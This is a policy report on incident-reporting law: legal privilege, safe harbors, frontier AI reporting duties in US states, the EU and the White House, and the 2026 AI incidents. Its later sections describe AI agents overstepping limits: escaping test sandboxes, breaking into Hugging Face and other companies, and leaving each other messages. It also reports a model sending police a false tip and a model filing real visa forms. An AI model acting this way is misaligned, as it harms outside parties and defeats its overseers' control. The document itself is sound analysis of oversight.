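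Companies try to protect this report with legal privilege, which lets them withhold communications with their lawyers and material prepared for a lawsuit. Their lawyers hire the consultants so that the investigation counts as legal work. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 professionals who respond to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often tell consultants not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations for improving security. Lawyers also limit who inside the company can see the findings, and discourage sharing them with insurers and the police.

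Recent court decisions have given companies more reason to be guarded with regulators. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs its consultants' report on a breach affecting about 100 million people. The bank had hired the same consultants for similar work before the breach, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that the report served ordinary business purposes. Other companies could easily conclude that sharing a full report with regulators makes it harder to keep from plaintiffs.

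This affects incident reports because a company can report only what someone has established. If consultants explain the cause by telephone and write nothing down, the staff who complete the final notice months later may have no record of the cause and not know it themselves. A law that punishes incomplete reports can do little about that. The company's engineers may not know the cause either, in which case the weakness stays open to the next attacker.

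The interviews can't show how common these practices are, since people with strong complaints may be more willing to talk. But consultants, insurers and lawyers have different interests, and their accounts broadly agreed. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting the findings whether or not a lawyer commissioned them, so that companies no longer gain by putting lawyers in charge. Plaintiffs could still question the company's engineers and examine its logs. The drawback is that they would lose a finished analysis of the company's failings, and its customers might find it harder to prove negligence.

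### Does a safe harbor excuse wrongdoing?

The obvious objection to all these protections is that they let people escape punishment they deserve. The 1968 immunity was particularly hard to defend because it covered everyone involved, even those who had been reckless. If one pilot flew recklessly and the other reported it, the report protected the reckless pilot. The FAA had closed both loopholes by 1979, when it narrowed the waiver for people who report to NASA. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the whole NASA programme. A safe harbor that protects obvious wrongdoers is unlikely to survive its first scandal, and people will not trust one they expect the government to withdraw.

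The schemes that have lasted exclude the worst conduct and attach conditions to the rest.

| Scheme | Time limit | What the reporter gains | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, since 1979 | 10 days after the violation | No fine or suspension | Deliberate violations, accidents, crimes, anyone with a violation in the past five years |
| Danish aviation | 72 hours after the event | No prosecution or discipline | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |
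| EPA audit policy | 21 days after discovery | 75% or 100% off the punitive part of a fine | Serious harm, repeated violations, anything the authorities found first |

All three have a time limit, so that nobody can wait to confess until an inspector arrives. The EPA also requires the company to repair the problem and give up the money it saved by not complying. European aviation law, as described by the Finnish regulator Traficom, similarly protects employees from their employers except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Lawmakers could attach the same conditions to other protections, such as the safe harbors that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends for outside evaluators of AI systems.

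Excluding accidents from a safe harbor is harder to justify for firms than for pilots. Investigators will examine a plane crash whether or not the pilot reports it, so the agency loses little by offering no protection. But a company may be the only one that knows its product has hurt somebody. A safe harbor that covers only harmless events will mostly bring in reports of harmless events, as the EPA's experience suggests.

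A rule against concealment matters most for candour. In the earlier example, mentioning the unread alert would add €5 million to the hotel group's fine, and the authority had a 10% chance of finding it. Suppose the rest of the fine is €10 million, and the authority waives fines only for facts that the report discloses and withdraws the whole waiver from a company that hides something. Mentioning the alert then costs nothing, while leaving it out costs €1.5 million on average, a tenth of the combined €15 million, so the group should mention it. A waiver that covered the entire incident whatever the report contained would give the group no reason to mention the alert.

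Suppose that guests who read about the alert could win an extra €3 million in court. Mentioning the alert would then cost €3 million, while hiding it would cost €1.5 million, plus the small chance that the guests find out anyway, so the group's lawyers will cut the sentence. The authority has already waived everything it can, so it can get the sentence back only by raising the chance of discovery, adding a penalty for the omission, or having a legislature bar the guests from using the report in court. With that last protection, the guests could still sue and ask for the logs. If they had the same 10% chance of finding the alert there, mentioning it in the report would cost the group about €300,000.

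## What must frontier AI developers report, when and to whom?

Lawmakers are now making the same choices about deadlines, powers and protections for frontier AI. California and the EU have reporting laws in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Since October 2026 the White House has demanded immediate reports, without citing a law that requires them, and three federal agencies have published voluntary practices. One serious accident could fall under all six regimes, which differ on what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts and who should receive the report.

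### California: fifteen days, if someone is hurt

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs pass. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that a developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

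The trigger is a "critical safety incident". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
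- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

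Under these definitions, a model's theft of $900 million would probably not count as an incident if the model hurt no one and did not deceive its developer. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, so it comes closest to covering near misses, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. If a developer tests whether its model will lie to its overseers and the model does, the developer need not report it. A lie during ordinary work inside the company can count, because the law covers internal use as well as released products.

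The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to the Office has to include only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use, according to the section's text as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The developer does not have to report the cause, the number of people affected or what it has done in response.

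The reports are exempt from public records requests. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with the names removed. So few companies train models of this size that readers may still be able to identify them.

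The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but that penalty does not apply to them. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers, but the reporting section gives it no power to demand logs or inspect a company. Members of the public can also report incidents, although the office may choose whether to review those reports. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents are protected from retaliation if they take concerns about catastrophic risk to the attorney general. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside companies that evaluate models have no such protection, and finds it unclear what consequences a report will have.

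California does not offer the kind of safe harbor available to pilots or polluters. The law's reporting section neither reduces the liability of developers that report nor stops the state or a plaintiff from using a report against them. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exception should help a company whose early account turns out to be wrong.

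### New York and Illinois: seventy-two hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed considerably before it took effect. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered many near misses, because it applied to events that had caused no harm if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Its examples included the escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

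According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, bringing some key definitions into line with California's. Developers must now report "critical safety incidents", as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of those in the earlier version. A developer can now be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

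Under the reporting model, if an unreported incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty must be at least four times the cost of reporting to persuade a developer to report. A $1 million fine would therefore work only when reporting would cost the developer $250,000 or less, while the original $10 million fine would have worked up to $2.5 million. Both thresholds are low for a company with revenue above $500 million, which could lose more than that from one week of bad publicity.

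New York kept its short deadline. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and must include the same four items as a report in California. New York also has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger and a similar exemption from public records law. The office may share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who brings any case. As in California, the fines apply only to large developers.

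Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows the same pattern, but developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The prosecutor therefore gets the report from the start, whereas in California and New York the office that receives it decides whether the prosecutor sees it. The Illinois attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

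Second, from 2028 large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must assess whether the company substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An auditor who compares the company's internal incident log with its filings could find incidents it failed to report, as Honda's auditors did. None of the other state laws requires a regular check like this. The duty to report begins a year earlier, on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

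All three states also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not an incident has occurred. In California and New York, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another schedule. In Illinois, they go to the emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). An agency could compare an incident report with what the company had recently told it about the same model.

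All three laws also punish a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. This makes reporting riskier because, although the laws set no fine for an accident itself, a report describing how a model got past a safeguard might show that the company had not been running the safeguard it promised.

### The EU: deadlines that depend on the harm

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious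 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, not the Act itself, sets these providers' deadlines in days. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Harm | First report due |
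|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, without proof. Companies get twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach. The shorter deadline for breaches makes sense because a breach may still be spreading, and outsiders can do more to stop it.

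Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks, and a final one is due within 60 days of its resolution. The reports cover much more than the American ones. They include the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, its recommendations to the authorities and an analysis of the root cause. They should also include any related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses. A near miss does not start a deadline under the Code, but a developer that has had several must collect them once a serious incident happens.

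The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A company that has not signed must still report under Article 55, but it can argue about how many days "without undue delay" allows.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act or for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. On the same assumptions as before, that would be enough to get the company to file a report that cost it €75 million.

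European officials have a duty to keep the information they receive confidential, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither protection guarantees leniency, so a company can still be fined for the conduct it reports.

The EU rules are least clear about testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, so if an unreleased model broke out of its test environment, the company could argue that it owed no report. The Code, however, calls for a report within five days if a model copies its own weights out of the company, which could easily happen during testing. Companies would find it harder to argue that the exemption covers tests on a model they have already released.

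### Washington: an order without a statute

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The commitment dealt with independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation.

On 9 October the White House Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had misused government and other systems. (Federal documents now call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and that none of this was optional. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories but cited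 no statute. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

The demand is broad because much of it is undefined. "Incidents" could range from the theft of model weights to a chatbot's rude answer. The Force did not name an office to receive reports, specify their contents or say whether "immediately" means after an incident occurs, after the company detects it or after the company understands it. It told Anthropic that it expected full transparency to the affected organisations and the public, whereas the states offer confidentiality. A developer that must publish an incident at once gains little from a state's promise to keep its report private.

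A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand. The Force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and a Pentagon undersecretary, whose department is a large potential customer. The demand may also become more specific. The Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

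That same month, three agencies supplied the definitions that the Force had left out. NIST (the federal standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA (the cybersecurity agency that will receive cyberattack reports from critical industries) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

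An "SI control incident" happens when an AI agent's "uninstructed actions" are significant and undermine the rules or safeguards with which its operator limits the task or keeps humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys instructions that a hacker hid in a web page, the event is not primarily a control incident, although it may well be a cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. An agent can also cause a control incident without any hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting a stranger without permission.

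An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. For example, an agent might try to reach the internet during a test and find a hole in the firewall, but an engineer notices the hole and stops the agent before it gets through. If the agent had got through, the event would be a control incident, even if the agent did no damage outside.

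This definition is far wider than California's because it depends on what the agent did to its controls rather than on who was hurt. It explicitly covers incidents during development and evaluation, even if they affected nothing outside the company. NSA (2026), a press release about the same document, describes control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed test would meet the full definition but arguably not the press release's. The agencies left a severity scale for future work, so each developer must decide what counts as "significant".

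Federal documents could eventually replace the states' reporting rules. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, though in New York it must send the state a copy of each report. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on those that choose it. The Force's statement seems too vague for a state to designate.

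### The six regimes together

| Regime | Trigger | Clock start | First report due | Recipient | Maximum fine for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or similar if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
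| Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or similar if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU (fines since August 2026) | Serious incident | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
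| White House demand (October 2026) | "Incidents involving their models" | Not stated | "Immediately" | Not stated | None named |
| Federal key practices (voluntary) | SI control incident | None in law | None in law | Affected parties, government and the public | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine describe the three state laws as substantially harmonised, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states coordinated them on purpose. The laws' definitions and penalties are harmonised, but their deadlines are less so. California allows 15 days, while the other two states allow 72 hours. Developers will probably work to 72 hours everywhere, since New York can pass a report to California on day three. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so the laws may not last in their current form.

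### One accident, several reports

A hypothetical accident at a developer subject to all of the rules shows how they interact. At 9 a.m. on Monday 3 May 2027, an AI agent that the developer uses internally gets round its network restrictions and crashes a hospital's medication system. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the developer's engineers discover that the agent reached an outside server, and they shut the agent down. At 9 a.m. on Thursday 6 May, the hospital calls to say that a patient received the wrong dose during the outage and is seriously ill. On the morning of Tuesday 11 May, the developer's lawyers conclude that the incident was a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

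On the first Tuesday, as far as the developer knows, it doesn't have to report anything to the states unless the agent deceived it in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The White House already expects to hear from it. Under the European Code, the five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach has probably started, which would make that report due on Sunday 9 May.

After the hospital's call, the developer knows that its agent reached the server and that someone was hurt. That probably supports a reasonable belief, which would make its Illinois report due by 9 a.m. on Sunday. Its New York report may be due then too. But New York's law has two starting points joined by "or", so the company could argue that its 72 hours began with the lawyers' conclusion and run until Friday 14 May. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the reasonable-belief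 test redundant, but the wording allows it. California's report is due on Friday 21 May if the company discovered the incident when the hospital called, or on Wednesday 26 May if discovery means reaching the legal conclusion.

The reporting model predicted this problem for deadlines that start with the firm's own finding. A critical safety incident is a legal category, and California's law does not define "loss of control," so a company can know every fact about an accident and still be debating whether it has "discovered" a critical safety incident. The European reporting period is harder to delay because it starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

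The state triggers also depend on what happens outside the company. If the hospital had never called, the developer would have known that its agent had crashed a stranger's server but not that anyone was hurt. None of the state reporting rules described here expressly requires the developer to find out, so it may avoid a duty to report by not asking the hospital about its patients.

The developer would file with at least five public bodies: California's emergency office, New York's new office, the Illinois agency, the Illinois attorney general and the European AI Office. It would also have to decide whom to tell in Washington. The American states would each get a few sentences. The AI Office would get a chain of events and later a root cause, and could use its powers to ask for more. An investigator who obtained all the reports would notice if they gave different dates for when the company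 knew that its agent had caused the harm. The company therefore has a reason to agree on one account before filing. This helps accuracy, but it may also lead the lawyers to cut every version down to match the shortest.

### What to write when the facts are missing

The California and New York laws make little provision for a developer that does not yet know what happened. Both allow it to file an amended report if it learns more, but neither requires one. Neither law sets a date for a second report, provides a field for marking a fact as unknown, or includes a procedure for retracting a report about an event that did not qualify. A nuclear operator or a European bank that filed the same first notice would owe a fuller report by a fixed date.

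The four required items make this harder, because a developer must give "the reasons the incident qualifies" in its first report, when it may only suspect that it does. An honest answer would then be that the company is unsure but has reasonable grounds for belief. That answer fits New York's rule for when the reporting clock starts, but it fits California's badly, because a company that is unsure can argue that it has not discovered anything yet.

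When Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, the accompanying memo provided that a developer reporting on a model that someone else had modified could describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). IRMI's detailed restatement of the final reporting rules does not include that provision, but a developer can still describe those limits in its short and plain statement.

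The European Code has the most direct rules on missing facts. A company that lacks some of the required information must say so in its report, and may give approximate dates if it has no exact ones. The updates due every four weeks then set deadlines for filling the gaps or reporting that they remain. The pipeline and financial rules are similar, but four weeks is a long time to wait for a correction while the model is still running.

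## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about reporting?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, before most of the new AI rules took effect, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computers. Few of these incidents clearly triggered a legal duty to report, so the companies mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and how much to say.

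### Hugging Face noticed first

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but AI agents built on the models escaped and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

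| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents probing its internal network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has had administrator control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
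| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
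| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |

Hugging Face itself caught the intruder and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company did not know whose agent it was. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to the broadcaster DW.

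OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, but the company did not notice anything wrong until 19 July. The alert that day concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

It then took about a day to find out who was responsible. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they combined it only because OpenAI made this routine request.

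### What the first account left out

OpenAI (2026) described its announcement of 21 July as preliminary and added to it on 28 and 29 July. The later accounts differ considerably from the first.

| Subject | 21 July | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | A "pre-release model" | An internal prototype never meant for release (28 July) |
| Who discovered the activity | OpenAI's security team, internally | An alert about OpenAI's own systems began the inquiry; evidence from Hugging Face helped establish the link (26 August) |
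| Other services | No accounts elsewhere mentioned | Agents had used accounts on four other services (28 July) |
| Damage at Hugging Face | Agents found a way to run code on its servers | They ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories (26 August) |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | Signs in May, June and early July (26 August) |

Most of these changes are what staged reporting is supposed to produce. OpenAI had known of its involvement for a day when it published, and nobody could have counted the affected machines by then. The line about its security team was true, but a reader would probably have concluded that OpenAI had traced the breach by itself. (The same announcement did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems.)

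The earlier warnings are different because OpenAI's staff had recorded them before the breach. They resemble the hotel group's unread alert, except that OpenAI's staff had read theirs and acted on them, though too weakly. Whoever drafted the July announcement may not have known about them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July how significant the agents' messages were. Cruise's leaders, by contrast, had discussed the missing fact that same morning.

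OpenAI published the warnings 36 days later and conceded that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The warnings are the most useful facts in the report for anyone suing the company. Publishing them counts against the prediction that a firm will describe the damage honestly but omit its worst failings, though by August OpenAI had good reason to expect that investigators would demand the logs.

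Independent checks on OpenAI's account were limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, to review the incident, and they published 91 pages on the same day as the technical report. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the breach but not the earlier warnings or the later discovery, so the public still has to rely mainly on OpenAI to learn what it knew and when. The security company CrowdStrike validated some key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist its lawyers, an arrangement companies use to keep forensic work privileged.

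### What the agencies heard

California's frontier AI law had been in force for six months, but the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As far as anyone knew, the agents had not injured anybody or caused a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). By September he was saying it had been a mistake to choose a narrower law over his earlier bill.

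OpenAI did notify the European AI Office. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, so the official can only have meant that OpenAI gave notice before its own part in the breach became public. If the official was right, OpenAI did so within about a day, since it made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July. The five-day deadline in the European Code would have expired on 25 July.

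It is harder to establish what OpenAI told the AI Office, because European officials must keep such notices confidential. The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

The EU AI Act may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably did not, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report it, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) found it unclear how that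 applies to a model that escapes from a closed test into real systems. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI launched the same month, which weakens OpenAI's case for the exemption.

OpenAI chose to report despite the doubt, when the Commission could not yet fine it for not reporting. But it also had little to gain from silence. Hugging Face had told the police, published its findings and found the name of an OpenAI server in its logs, so the chance of discovery in the reporting model was close to one.

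### Incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI behaved differently when discovery was less likely. On 4 September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

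A week later, other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the episode and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had not reported the wiki episode to the AI Office either.

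Of three OpenAI incidents that outsiders had exposed by mid-September, the company had formally reported one to Brussels. It may not have had to report all three, because spam on a dormant wiki may well not be a "serious incident". Euractiv's headline said that OpenAI broke the rules, but its article acknowledged that the law does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI is reading the duty narrowly, which a developer can do at little risk while the Commission has not enforced the wording against anyone.

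OpenAI published its framework for reporting incidents on 16 September, along with further cases of models acting in unexpected ways. The company disclosed these cases because independent researchers had embarrassed it, not because a deadline had expired.

### A false tip and twenty visa forms

Anthropic began disclosing break-ins by its Claude models on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. By 9 September it had described four cases in which the models entered real outside systems during hacking tests, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

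In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents that involved no hacking. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself.

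In July, another Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police objected to the delay, which they put at about two months. For nearly all of that time, Anthropic didn't know there was anything to report. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery might have shortened the delay by a few days.

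The police could not have closed the gap themselves. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, a Fortune story from October 2026, reports that they had marked the tip as spam. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but a police force that receives a false tip, or a consulate that receives an incomplete form, has no reason to suspect an AI company. Only the developer's logs can therefore show what happened. Anthropic also seems to have been slow to check those logs, since its model was still filing visa forms three months after the first.

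These two disclosures are the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will report an incident without being forced to. The chance that anyone would have traced the tip to Anthropic was tiny, and the reporting model predicts that a firm will stay silent when discovery is that unlikely and the penalty is small. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its reputation for caution or feared that an employee would talk. It was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to disclose bad news before investors bought.

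### Meta and Google follow

In late July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes, and that the others' silence did not mean they had none. Within weeks, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed the same of its Gemini model, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

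Both confirmations followed OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and it is not clear that either company would have come forward unprompted. The order fits the prediction that reports cluster after similar disclosures by other firms. But the companies may have found their incidents only after Hugging Face showed what to look for, since any competent security team would then have searched its old logs. We therefore can't tell from the August timing whether a developer had hidden an incident or had never noticed it.

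### Letters, a subpoena and a lawsuit

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's first announcement, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to the company. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), they asked OpenAI to preserve all relevant documents, protect staff who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show that it was able to run them safely. They also accused the company of playing down the breach and responding vaguely. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's first account lacks detail because the facts are not yet known or because the company is withholding them.

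California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued the company in November. The suit blames a lack of safeguards for the Hugging Face hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Because the suit concerns the underlying conduct, OpenAI could file no report, comply fully with California's reporting law, and still face the state in court over the same event.

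In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, announced the AI Office's requests for information on security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

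A few days after the White House demanded immediate reports, its task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report incidents to federal officials.

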